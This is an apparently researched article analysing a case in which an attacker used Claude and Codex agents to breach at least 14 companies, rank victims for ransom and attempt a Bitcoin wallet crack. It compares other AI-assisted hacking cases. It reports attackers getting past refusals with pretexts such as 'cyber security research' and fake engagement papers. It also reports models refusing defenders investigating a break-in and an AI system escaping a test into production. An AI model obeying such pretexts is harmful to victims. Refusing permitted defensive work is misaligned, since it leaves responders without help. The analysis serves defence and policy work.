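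The story is plausible because real testers also scan servers, exploit known vulnerabilities, collect passwords and write up the results. OALABS writes that in many cases "who pays for the report" is the only difference between a legitimate exercise and a ransomware incident. It compares this case with the ransomware gang Conti's leaked playbook, which it had studied some years earlier.

That describes the individual steps well but a whole campaign less accurately. A genuine test has a client, an agreed list of systems and usually an end date. This attacker scanned whole ranges of addresses and broke into at least 14 companies, which no single client could have authorized. But a model mostly works from the current session, which can look like a genuine test if it involves only one company.

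Cisco Talos found one model that required written terms of engagement or a link to a bug bounty program before it would test a company's systems. Its reply warned that going ahead without permission would be illegal. In many other cases in the same collection, an unsupported claim of permission was enough. In one set of 64 sessions, a model required written authorization before running a particular exploit against a live website, but in other conversations it accepted the user's word and went on to attack passwords.

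Asking for paperwork more consistently would probably stop some people, especially those who didn't expect to be asked. It would have done less against this attacker, who had AI-written engagement documents. A model can notice if such a document contradicts itself, but it normally can't contact the supposed client, so someone outside the conversation would have to.

Uren concludes that legitimate and criminal hacking are impossible to tell apart "without additional context", and OALABS's Sergei Frankoff doubts that even humans can distinguish them. That's probably true of a single prompt, but Frankoff and his colleagues had no trouble recognizing a crime when they had the whole working directory. A safeguard's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how much of the activity it has access to.

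### The argument against more refusals

In a note in the report, Frankoff argues against "further crippling" the models with more false positives, meaning blocks on legitimate work. His main reasons are that stricter models would hinder people who defend computer systems and that attackers could do the same things with less restricted models.

Some good evidence supports the first, including the blocks OALABS met while building ASF Triage. flyingpenguin writes that the researchers met more resistance than the attacker did, but this is a guess, because OALABS doesn't say how many times Claude blocked them.

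A more serious example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 an AI system that was supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Claude Opus and Claude Fable refused to help the company's security staff reconstruct the attack, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*. The article discloses that Claude helped to research and draft it, and cites Hugging Face's own incident report for the refusals. Investigating a break-in means handling malicious code and commands, so a safeguard that reacts to such material can stop the victim, who is usually in more of a hurry, as easily as the intruder.

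The second reason depends on what other models can do. Frankoff names Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Uren cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5 with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, the model this attacker used. Kimi 2.5, released about two months after Opus 4.5, performed competitively on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

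Uren thinks this attacker could "easily" get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, another model that runs locally. That is plausible, particularly because the attacker relied on flaws that were already public, but nobody appears to have tested it by giving the recorded prompts to Qwen or Kimi. Uren also writes that open-weight models speed up experts' work but can't yet run fully automated campaigns on request. This attacker was not an expert, so that doesn't clearly support the claim about Qwen.

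The evidence from attackers' behavior is mixed. Check Point Research found users of criminal forums recommending running open models on one's own hardware to avoid monitoring, and Cisco Talos saw one attacker give up on a restricted model and finish the job with an unrestricted version. But Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos collection mostly used closed models. This attacker collected other people's Claude installations even though Kimi was free to download. Presumably Claude was better or easier to use, or he had no reason to switch while it was still carrying out his requests.

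The argument has probably become stronger since June. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Attackers should soon have several unrestricted models as capable as Opus 4.5 to choose from, if they don't already.

flyingpenguin adds that an attacker who runs a model locally "leaves nothing" for investigators. This isn't quite right. An agent program can save session logs on the disk whichever model it calls. What would be missing is the record at the AI company.

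### The case for slowing attackers down

Frankoff's critics can accept that refusals don't stop everyone, because a refusal still hinders an unskilled attacker more than a skilled one. An experienced hacker can write the missing step by hand or find it elsewhere, but this attacker depended on Claude for nearly every technical step. Setting up another model also takes some time and knowledge, and some people will give up.

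The Talos logs give some support to this. After the model began objecting, the user with the Android TVs had to argue for every further change, and Cisco Talos notes that fixing problems then took constant effort. The user might still have succeeded, but could no longer just type two words and wait.

In the same logs, Talos also found that most attackers could persuade the models with little effort and no sophisticated technique, across all the models it looked at. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection", but also that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

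It is hard to decide where to add refusals. Stricter blocks on monetization would affect few security professionals, but they would come after the theft. Blocks on scanning and exploits would protect victims much better, but professionals need help with those tasks most. Some requests fall in between, such as copying a whole production database to an outside server. Few security tests require this, so a model could reasonably be stricter about it than about scanning. In this case, such a block might have left the attacker with access to the companies but much less of their data.

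### Verified access and account monitoring

One way around the conflict is to make the models strict for most users and less strict for people whose work the company has checked, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have programs that do this. Helton, a security professional whose requests Claude blocked in April 2026, applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use cybersecurity activities", meaning work that can serve either defense or attack, but still excluded ransomware. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity for high-risk security work and companies apply for access for a whole team.

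A strict default could have made a real difference here, because the attacker used an installation that belonged to a web developer, who had no obvious reason to ask for permission to hack servers. Claude would have refused much of the work from that account, whatever story the attacker told. Professionals would have to fill in a form and wait a few days, which is tolerable for planned work but a serious problem when they are responding to a break-in.

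Verification confirms a person's identity or occupation, but a verified tester can still attack a company that never gave permission. It also makes some accounts more valuable to steal, because an attacker who copied a verified security professional's installation might get the extra permissions along with the login. Helton was also not convinced that the remaining limits on ransomware were firm, and described them as more of a suggestion than a hard control.

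The AI company can also look at what an account does over weeks. A filter that judges one request at a time can miss an attack made up of ordinary-looking requests, but the company can compare sessions. An account that had built websites for months and then began probing strangers' servers would stand out. Some developers do take up security work, so the change alone wouldn't prove misuse, but the company could contact the account's owner, which the model can't do. In this case, the developer could have told Anthropic that someone else was using the account.

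The company can also help victims. In the 2025 espionage case, according to Fortune, Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts as it identified them, told the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. A refusal does none of that, and it may be counterproductive if it sends the attacker to a model on private hardware, where no AI company can see what they do next. The forum users who recommend such models to avoid monitoring seem to consider monitoring a risk to them.

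Monitoring is slower than a refusal, however, and stolen accounts make it slower still. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group that used a single stolen key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and deliberately mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. The attacker in the OALABS case had the developer's installation for about four months, but it is unclear whether its login worked throughout. The other stolen copies in the directory might be spares or replacements for accounts that Anthropic had banned.

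Uren and Biasini would both rely less on the AI companies. Uren wants governments to focus on improving security at companies and public bodies, because he expects powerful models to run on ordinary desktop computers soon. Biasini advises companies to log what AI agents do on their networks and to set up decoy systems that trap attackers' agents. "Don't trust model guardrails," he told Axios. His advice is sensible for a company that could be a target, and it doesn't conflict with improving the safeguards. Patched servers would have made this attack harder, whichever model the attacker used.

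### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

Neither company appears to have commented publicly on this case. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which includes the months when this attacker was active. But the report describes a selection of the "most notable and novel" activity, and no published account appears to link any of its cases to the OALABS logs.

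Anthropic says that in each case in the report it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and partners where appropriate. Its response to the affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion collective, included banning accounts and working with victims.

OpenAI's general guidance for Codex is broadly similar. According to VPNCentral's summary, OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and uses automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI has acknowledged that these measures may affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusts them.

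Both companies have released models with newer safeguards than those in the logs, but none of the changes appears to be a response to this attacker. Kashif reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 redirects risky security requests to Claude Opus, a less capable model. The fallback is Opus 4.8, three generations newer than the Opus model in the logs. It may still not be very reassuring, because flyingpenguin points out that the attacker broke into 14 companies with an Opus model, and no public test has checked whether Opus 4.8 would accept the same requests.

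Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the related Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful security work. This is mildly encouraging, but only selected companies had access to Mythos, so few criminals could have tried it, and the finding covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected. All the cyber operations in its report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are also the models that future attackers like this one would be most likely to find on a stolen account.

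The recovered logs don't show whether Anthropic's monitoring flagged the developer's account, when the attacker's access ended or whether anyone warned the 14 companies. Anthropic should be able to see all three.

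## The victims, the stolen data and the attempted thefts

No public account appears to name any of the 14 companies or give their industries or countries. OALABS recovered records of the breaches, so its researchers presumably know who most of the victims are.

### What "at least 14 companies" means

The stolen invoices and live databases suggest that the victims were active businesses, but reveal little else about them. The victims may have had little in common, since the attacker searched whole ranges of addresses.

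Two of the press accounts could mislead readers about the victims' industries. HEAL Security specializes in healthcare, but its article is a repost and mentions no hospital or clinic. VPNCentral mentions healthcare, emergency services, government and religious institutions, but those were among at least 17 targets of an earlier extortion operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

It is also unclear what counted as a breach. Kashif writes that the attacker "accessed data" from at least 14 companies, while TechRadar writes that he broke into 14 organizations and stole sensitive data. A breach could mean anything from Claude looking around one server to the theft of a whole customer database. HEAL Security reports that Claude copied entire production databases, but doesn't say how many companies they came from. There is therefore good evidence that the attacker got into all 14 companies and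 copied data from some of them, but it's less clear that he did so from every one.

The number is also a minimum, although headlines tend to drop the "at least". The logs have gaps, and OALABS may also have left out hacked servers whose owners it couldn't identify, since an internet address may lead only to the hosting company that rents out the machine.

### Others the attacker harmed or targeted

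The attacker also harmed people and organizations that the figure of 14 probably leaves out. The table lists everyone the accounts mention.

| Who | What the attacker did | Among the 14 companies? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies | Broke in, and copied data from at least some | Yes |
| The software developer | Broke into the developer's server and copied the Claude installation | Probably not |
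| Owners of other Claude installations | Kept copies of their installations in archives | Unclear |
| The friend of OALABS | Used the friend's server as a staging host | Probably not |
| Owners of personal servers | Took over the servers | No, Kashif lists them separately |
| Owner of a Bitcoin payment server | Copied an encrypted wallet file | Unclear |
| Owners of fourteen hacked machines | Enlisted the machines in an attempt to open the wallet | Some may be |
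| A person and their family | Tried to steal data from their accounts, but Claude refused | No |

Some of these rows may overlap, so adding them together would not give a reliable total number of victims. For example, the developer's server could be one of the "personal servers", and the attacker could have used any hacked machine for the wallet.

The owner of a staging host can be harmed even if the attacker takes nothing from it. The attacks would have appeared to come from the friend's server, so the friend could have received complaints, come under suspicion or had the server's address blocked by other networks. The friend was better placed to deal with this than most people who find an intruder on their server, because the friend knew a group of malware researchers.

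The 14 companies' customers, employees and suppliers may also be affected if the copied databases and invoices contain their details. They could easily outnumber everyone in the table, but none of the accounts includes an estimate.

### What the attacker copied

HEAL Security reports that Claude took the databases and other data, including invoices, financial records, personal data, API keys and login details for cloud services. VPNCentral's list is similar and adds administrators' sessions, but it describes all of these as things the attacker used Claude "to look for". HEAL Security's list is probably the better guide to what the attacker got, because VPNCentral's may include data that Claude looked for but didn't find.

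Until a company cancels a stolen password or API key, the attacker may be able to log in again, even if the company has fixed the flaw that first let him in. A stolen administrator's session, the record that keeps the administrator logged in, carries a similar risk because a thief who copies it can sometimes use the account without knowing the password.

Personal data is harder to deal with because people can't easily change their names, home addresses or dates of birth. A fraudster may still be able to use a copied customer database years later.

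Invoices show who pays whom, how much and when. Criminals can use this information for business email compromise, a fraud in which they pose as a supplier or manager and ask an employee to send money to a new account. According to Help Net Security, the attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit that included this fraud, extortion, direct theft, and the sale of data or access. The victim of a fake invoice might work for a customer of the hacked company and never learn where the fraudster got the details.

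The accounts don't give the number of records, people or files, or the total amount of data, so this case can't be ranked by size against other data breaches. Even "entire production databases" could be small, because a small company's database might cover only a few hundred customers.

The discovery in June did not recover any of the stolen data. The friend removed the attacker from one server, but HEAL Security reports that Claude had copied the databases to a machine the attacker controlled. If that machine was separate from the server, such as the one at Vultr, he may still have all the data.

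### The "Goldmine" ranking

After several break-ins, the attacker asked Claude for ransom estimates, calling the request "cyber security research", and Claude wrote the "Goldmine" report in response. According to OALABS, the report ranked the companies by projected dollar amounts, while each "PENTEST-REPORT" file covered a single target.

The ranking Claude gave the attacker could be more useful to a criminal than the individual reports. Extortion takes time, since someone has to find the right person to contact, write to them and negotiate. An inexperienced attacker with 14 victims would therefore want to know which one to approach first.

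The press accounts don't reproduce the dollar amounts, which were estimates of what the attacker might earn. Such estimates are a poor measure of the damage, because a victim's losses can be much higher or lower. A company that refuses to pay a ransom gives the attacker nothing, but it may still have to hire investigators, rebuild servers, inform its customers and pay lawyers, and one that pays has most of those costs as well as the ransom.

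The estimates are probably poor even as forecasts of the attacker's income. How much a company will pay depends on how much it fears publication, whether it has insurance, what its lawyers advise and whether it believes the threat. Claude could learn little of this from a copied database. It could look at the company's revenue and how sensitive the data seemed, and perhaps compare them with ransoms reported in the news. But news reports overrepresent large payments, and a novice working alone would have less leverage than a well-known ransomware gang.

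Many gangs also encrypt their victims' systems, which gives companies an urgent reason to pay because they can't work without them. None of the accounts describes this attacker encrypting or deleting a company's data. He could have threatened to publish what he had copied, but the companies still had their data and could keep working. An estimate based on typical ransomware payments would therefore be too high.

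HEAL Security calls the figures estimated "revenue potential", while OALABS calls them projected ransom values. HEAL Security's wording is easier to misread, because "revenue" could suggest that the attacker was receiving money or that the list ranked the companies by their sales.

### The attempt on a Bitcoin wallet

The attacker's largest attempted theft was of bitcoin. According to HEAL Security, he copied an encrypted wallet database from a Lightning Network node that held close to 70 BTC. The Lightning Network is a system for fast Bitcoin payments, and a node is a server that sends, receives or forwards them. Kashif values the attempted theft at $4 million.

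A wallet file contains the secret keys that authorize payments, not the coins themselves. Encryption makes those keys unreadable without a password. The attacker had copied the file but didn't have the password, so he couldn't spend anything.

He then had Claude plan an attempt to recover the password that split the work among fourteen machines he had already hacked. HEAL Security reports that these included government servers, but doesn't say which government they belonged to or whether all fourteen machines took part. The attempt failed, according to Kashif.

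The failure shows little about Claude's abilities, because a password that is long and random enough can withstand any amount of skill and a great deal of computing power. The accounts don't explain why this attempt failed. The password may have been strong, the plan may have been bad, or the attacker may have lost access to the machines before the work finished.

The money may still be at risk, because the attacker may still have the file and could keep trying passwords or pass it to someone else. The owner could protect the funds by moving them to a new wallet, but would first have to know about the theft. Bitcoin transactions are public, so someone who knows the node's addresses could check whether the money has moved since June, though a transfer by the owner might look the same as one by a thief. Nobody appears to have published such a check.

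The $4 million may also overstate what a thief could have taken. Lightning nodes keep much of their money in channels, which are balances shared between two nodes, so part of the money in a channel can belong to the other node. It's unclear whether the 70 BTC includes the other nodes' shares.

### The two fourteens

HEAL Security reports that the attacker breached 14 organizations and that the wallet attempt involved 14 machines. Nothing in the accounts indicates that he used one machine from each organization.

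The 14 companies and the 14 machines are separate counts. One company can have many servers, and the attacker had also hacked machines that belonged to individuals. HEAL Security refers to government "servers" in the plural, so at least two of the 14 machines belonged to a government. The two sets therefore can't match if all 14 victims are companies in the ordinary sense. HEAL Security and TechRadar both call the victims "organizations", so "companies" may be a loose term, but even then the sets wouldn't necessarily match.

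The simplest explanation is coincidence. One of the numbers may instead have come from a misreading of the OALABS report that later articles repeated. At least the figure for the companies is reliable, because it appears in OALABS's own overview.

### Whether the attacker made any money

Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker sold the data, collected a ransom or stole any funds, according to Help Net Security. TechRadar, which relies on Help Net Security, writes more broadly that OALABS could find no evidence of monetization "in any way", including sales on the dark web. This could suggest that the researchers searched criminal markets for the data. They may have, but Help Net Security refers only to the logs. *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex* is more cautious and says it remains unclear whether the attacker made any money.

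The logs don't include anything the attacker did outside the agents. They also end no later than June, so they wouldn't show later sales of stolen data. A database copied in May, for example, could be sold in the autumn.

The attacker's requests to the agents do suggest that he had made little or no money by then. He asked Claude for ways to profit and had Codex research how criminals sell access to companies, which suggests he didn't yet have a buyer. He was also applying for jobs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people with some criminal income also look for work, and someone who has already sold one database may want advice on getting a better price for the next.

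He did get some things of value without paying for them. He ran his attacks from other people's servers and, if the developer's login still worked, used the developer's account for his Claude sessions. These gains are small compared with $4 million in bitcoin, but the owners of the servers and the account lost something whether or not he sold any data.

In the extortion operation that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, the attacker also used Claude Code to break into organizations and analyze their data, but then went further and sent the victims ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. A demand doesn't prove that anyone paid, but a victim who receives one can report it or show it to investigators. Nothing public shows that the attacker in the OALABS case ever contacted a victim.

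### Lasting damage and warnings to the victims

The accounts contain almost nothing about what happened to the companies afterwards. None reports an outage, a fraud against a company's customers, a lawsuit or a fine, and no company appears to have made a public statement about the case. The lack of statements is weak evidence that the damage was small, because some companies may not know that anyone broke in. Copying a database leaves the original in place and working, so employees may notice nothing.

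No public breach notice appears to mention the case either, though one of the companies could have published a notice that nobody has linked to it. Notices to customers usually give the date of a breach and the data involved, but they seldom describe the attacker. A company that found an intruder in April would have had no reason to mention Claude. Without the companies' names, outsiders can't search for their notices.

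The companies' legal duties depend on where they are and what the attacker took. In the European Union, for example, a company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a company never discovers the breach, neither the regulator nor its customers will hear about it.

It therefore matters whether anyone warned the victims. OALABS was well placed to do so because it had the "PENTEST-REPORT" files. A company that received its own file could have closed the hole and changed the stolen passwords within a day. But there is no public account of whether OALABS, Anthropic or anyone else contacted the companies, the owner of the wallet or the government whose servers the attacker had hacked.

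ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Used in Cyber Attacks on 14 Companies* (2026) says that "affected organizations" are among those now investigating, which would mean that at least some of them know about the attacks. But it is an AI-generated summary of other articles and gives no source for the statement, and no account by a named writer says the same.

OALABS may well have warned the companies privately. Researchers often do this through a country's computer emergency response team, which passes reports to the organizations concerned, and they don't always mention it when they publish. OALABS had little time to do it beforehand, since the friend made contact in early June and the report came out on the 16th. Leaving out the companies' names is consistent with such caution, because publishing them would have shown other criminals which companies had a known way in.

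## Whether the case shows that AI lowers the skill needed for hacking

OALABS concluded that the attacker didn't need to be an expert, because Claude did much of the technical work, for which he "appeared to lack" the skill. Help Net Security quotes this conclusion and presents the case as confirming an old warning that AI agents would open hacking to less skilled people.

The conclusion that AI lowered the skill needed for these break-ins depends on three claims: the attacker had little skill, the break-ins took more skill than he had, and Claude made up the difference. The logs strongly support the third claim because they record Claude doing the work. They are weaker evidence of how much the attacker knew, and the break-ins may not have taken much skill, since he used publicly known flaws.

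### How much the attacker knew

According to flyingpenguin, the hacker asked Claude, before it wrote a report, whether an attacker would have a chance of getting a shell, which is a command line on the target's machine. This is the best published evidence that he had little skill. He knew what a shell was and presumably why it mattered, but he relied on Claude to judge whether getting one was possible. An experienced tester would usually judge this from the scan results, though one in a hurry might ask too.

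His short prompts are weaker evidence of low skill, because people with relevant experience can write them too. Cisco Talos describes a bulk-mail operator who sometimes typed only "u do it" and expected the AI to inspect the server, choose a method and check the result. Talos rates this operator as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems and novice to intermediate at programming.

The CV and the home address show that the attacker was careless about secrecy, but a careless person can still be technically skilled. The hacker behind a much larger operation, which breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, also left conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*.

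The attacker also did some things that suggest basic competence. He moved whole Claude installations between servers, ran them remotely and had collected several. It's unclear how much of this he did unaided. OALABS found that Claude took part in the break-in to the developer's server, so the theft from it may not be evidence of his own ability. But he needed access to an agent before it could help him, and the published accounts don't explain how he first got that access. He may have broken into a server by himself or simply opened an account.

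A closer reading of the logs could answer more of this question. Talos judged the skill of a Portuguese-speaking operator in its collection by looking at which tools the person handled comfortably and what they had to ask. The operator knew several standard testing programs but asked how to run code the AI had written and needed basic explanations of things like cookies. Talos concluded that this was a junior-to-intermediate tester with less experience as a programmer. No account of the OALABS logs gives such a detailed assessment.

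OALABS's conclusion could hold even if the attacker was an expert who typed lazily. If his prompts contained almost no technical knowledge, a beginner could have typed the same words and probably got similar results. But an expert might still have contributed in ways that are hard to see in the prompts, such as picking promising address ranges or noticing when Claude had gone wrong.

### How much skill the break-ins took

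Amateurs were breaking into companies long before coding agents existed. The free program Metasploit has packaged exploits for known flaws since 2003, so its users often only have to pick an exploit and enter the target's address. Security professionals call people who depend on such tools "script kiddies".

Some break-ins take even less skill. Talos describes a Turkish-speaking operator who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The operator got in by trying blank, default and weak passwords on file-sharing programs. The operator's records listed 814 accessible installations of one such program, and at its peak the operation had 582 miners connected. The operator used AI for other work on the same servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations directly connects AI to the mining.

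Since the OALABS attacker relied on known flaws, a patient amateur might have managed some of the 14 break-ins with ready-made exploits. Nobody has published a list of the flaws used at each company, so outsiders can't tell how many break-ins this applies to.

But ready-made tools cover only some known flaws. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that script kiddies used to depend on more skilled programmers for their attack code, whereas Claude Code can write and run it on demand. An amateur with an agent can try to exploit many more flaws, and may not have to wait for someone to publish an exploit.

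### What an agent adds to ready-made tools

Even with a large collection of exploits, an amateur has to choose one that fits the target, work out what went wrong if it fails, and decide what to do after getting in. Many would give up at the first error message they didn't recognize.

Agents are good at continuing past such errors. When the Portuguese-speaking operator in the Talos collection asked the AI to test a website, it wrote a tool, ran it, found that a filter was blocking its requests, changed them and carried on. It ran more than 500 commands for this operator over 64 sessions.

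Agents can also explain what they find. In the Mexican case, a custom program sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's models, which produced 2,597 reports on how the systems were set up, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*. Claude explained the contents of a database to the OALABS attacker and estimated their value, whereas an exploit from a public collection only gives its user access.

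An AI agent's persistence doesn't guarantee success. The Portuguese-speaking operator's AI tried about 1.9 million passwords against one site, and none of them worked. Another AI carried out more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking operator and found recordings from live camera services, but it failed to take control of a server.

The mail operator's experience suggests that human skill still matters for catching the AI's mistakes. The AI spent a substantial share of its sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused, and it produced delivery statistics that made no sense. The operator noticed because he understood email, but a beginner might have believed the numbers.

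### The missing comparison

To measure how much Claude helped this attacker, researchers would need to know how a similar person did without it, and nobody has that information. They would also need his success rate, which they can't calculate without knowing how many targets he tried. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret on its own, since anyone with older tools might have been able to break into the same servers easily.

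The research organization RAND has come closest to making the comparison, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested people on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately flawed practice system. Both novices and technically trained people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and chatbot access to the leading models of August 2025. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

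Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only a little, to deal with hung processes.

That is good evidence that an agent can do what novices with chatbots could not. But the follow-up tested the agent alone, not a new group of novices using it, who might misread a result or stop too early. One model also saved time by building on progress an earlier model had made on the same target. Practice systems are easier than real ones in some ways, because they always have a solution and nobody was defending these. Opus 4.6 is also slightly newer than the Opus 4.5 in the OALABS logs.

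The OALABS case fills some of these gaps because it involved a real attacker and real companies. RAND's tests provide part of the comparison that the logs lack. Together, the logs and the tests are much stronger evidence that agents lower the skill needed than the logs alone.

Two other studies provide limited evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than human-only teams at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. The analysis covered 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams, but the organizers don't appear to have assigned teams at random, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled to begin with. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is closer to the amateur's situation. It followed an undergraduate with no hacking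 experience who used an AI agent system on tasks from a national contest, but one student isn't enough to estimate how much AI helps.

The OALABS logs could support a more direct test, which nobody appears to have run. Researchers could set up servers with the same flaws and ask beginners to break in, some with an agent and others with only the tools that existed before agents.

### The Mexican government breaches

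The Israeli company Gambit Security investigated break-ins at nine Mexican federal and state agencies, and its report includes some of the counts that are missing for the OALABS attacker. According to the passage Hackread quotes, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, so the attacker was directing the AI fairly often.

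Claude Code ran around 75 percent of the remote commands. The attacker gave the AI a 1,084-line hacking manual and used a custom 17,550-line program. Gambit recovered more than 400 attack scripts and exploits for 20 known flaws.

The attacker looks more like a capable person working much faster than like a beginner. Hackread writes that AI let one hacker do the work of a whole team, which is a claim about labor more than skill. The attacker supplied a long manual, and so probably had some idea of how a break-in should go. But the manual could have been found online, and an AI may have written the custom program, so neither proves long experience.

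The prompts don't show whether the user was skilled either. According to the press account that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the user asked Claude to find flaws, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft. A beginner could make the same requests. Anthropic reportedly investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Nobody has reported a similar response in the OALABS case.

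There may have been more than one attacker. Hackread and Expert Insights describe one person, but Live Science attributes the break-ins to "a small group of individuals". Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, appears to connect the Mexican activity with a June 2026 campaign in which attackers also used several models to troubleshoot problems. If the same people were behind both, the case would be better evidence that AI helps an established operation than that it can replace one.

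The size of the theft isn't a good measure of the attacker's skill. The attacker accessed 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority, but a single database can hold the records of a whole country's taxpayers. Gambit's researchers blame the agencies for not updating software or changing passwords often enough, and attackers without AI also exploit these weaknesses.

### What Cisco Talos found across skill levels

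Cisco Talos's August 2026 study is more useful for comparing attackers because it covers people with different levels of skill. It concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much they get out of AI. Unskilled users could make malicious tools that worked but were limited and hard to improve. Skilled users built highly effective systems for breaking into targets or finding unreported flaws.

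The table shows four of the operators that Talos describes.

| Operator | Talos's view of their skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a tool that floods services with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, then repeated arguments with the model over changes |
| Bulk-mail operator | Intermediate to advanced at email, novice to intermediate at programming | A working platform with persistent faults |
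| French-speaking credential thief | Intermediate at running attacks, novice to intermediate at programming | Data from 54 targets |
| Portuguese-speaking tester | Junior to intermediate at security, less experienced at programming | Working test tools, but no login from about 1.9 million passwords |

Only the first of these people is clearly unskilled. The others mostly knew how to run an operation but needed AI to write the code. The French-speaking operator, for example, used it to turn public exploit code into a large program for collecting passwords and keys. Talos found no sign of original research, and some of the program's features didn't work as advertised.

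Talos's conclusion is hard to reconcile with OALABS's. If skill largely determines results, an unskilled attacker should have done badly, yet this one breached at least 14 companies. He may have been more capable than his prompts suggest. He may also have been giving agents a task they do especially well, since a break-in has a clear endpoint, while the traffic-flooding tool had to keep working with nearly 2,000 devices. As far as anyone knows, he made no money, which would fit Talos's view that novices have limited success.

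Talos doesn't say how many people or logs are in its collection, so its conclusion is a judgment based on selected cases. It also assessed people's skill from the same files that showed how well they did. An operator whose project kept failing may have looked less skilled partly because of those failures, which would exaggerate the link between skill and success.

### More than 100 companies in October 2026

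*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who began using AI agents to attack shopping websites on 25 September 2026. By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

The hacker used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. As Snorre Fagerland (2026) explains in *Inside Cairn*, a user gives the program a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they find to a shared board, decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal or run out of options. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to. Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the hacker's control panels open on the internet and could watch the attacks as they happened.

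The figures imply a success rate of about 8 percent, or one site in 12. At that rate, the OALABS attacker would have needed about 170 targets to breach 14 companies. The French-speaking operator in the Talos study had an input list of 9,180 hosts and data from 54 targets, or about one in 170 if the operator tried the whole list. At that rate, 14 breaches would take nearly 2,400 targets. An attacker who scans whole address ranges could reach either number of targets.

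Fagerland estimated that the October campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, or about $50 per successful break-in. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a consistent figure of around $5 per attempt. These figures leave out servers and the hacker's own time. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, far longer than the practice challenges took in RAND's tests, though presumably nobody had to be at the keyboard for most of that time.

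The counts are approximate. Fagerland's report gives more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels, while Reuters gives more than 1,200 attempted sites, perhaps because it counted later. Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's records, but most of the victims did not reply, and it couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. One company told Reuters that the affected site held only product support information. Breaking into such a site is much less serious than copying a whole production database, so this case wasn't necessarily seven times as damaging as the OALABS one.

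The hacker's instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined some preferred tactics. In one case the agents found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched records for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff".

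This is the strongest evidence of the three that an agent can do advanced technical work with very little human input, but it doesn't show that the hacker was a beginner. Fagerland found signs of extensive automation in how the hacker fed tasks to the agents. A typical task covered shopping sites with a certain amount of traffic, where a browser program had already confirmed that customers could place orders. Someone had to plan and build this automation, even if an AI wrote the code. The OALABS attacker, by contrast, typed his requests one at a time.

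### Who leaves logs behind

Researchers learned what happened in each of these cases because the attackers left records where others could find them, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Fagerland saw no obvious activity by state-sponsored groups on the Cairn panels, and remarks that such groups presumably know how to secure their dashboards. If carelessness tends to go with inexperience, recovered logs will make the people who use AI for hacking look less skilled than they are.

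Another bias makes the amateurs look more successful. OALABS heard about this attacker because he was using someone else's server to attack other people. A beginner who asked an agent for help, got nowhere and gave up would also leave logs, but probably on a home computer that no researcher will examine. Researchers are also more likely to write about someone who breached 14 companies than about someone who breached none, so we can't tell from the logs how many amateurs fail for each one who succeeds.

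One discovery can also lead researchers to similar cases. Fagerland searched for open Cairn panels after Gambit found Cairn in use on an attacker's server. That search was less likely to find attackers who used other software, however skilled they were.

These biases don't cast doubt on what this attacker did with Claude, but they make it risky to generalize from him to other amateurs.

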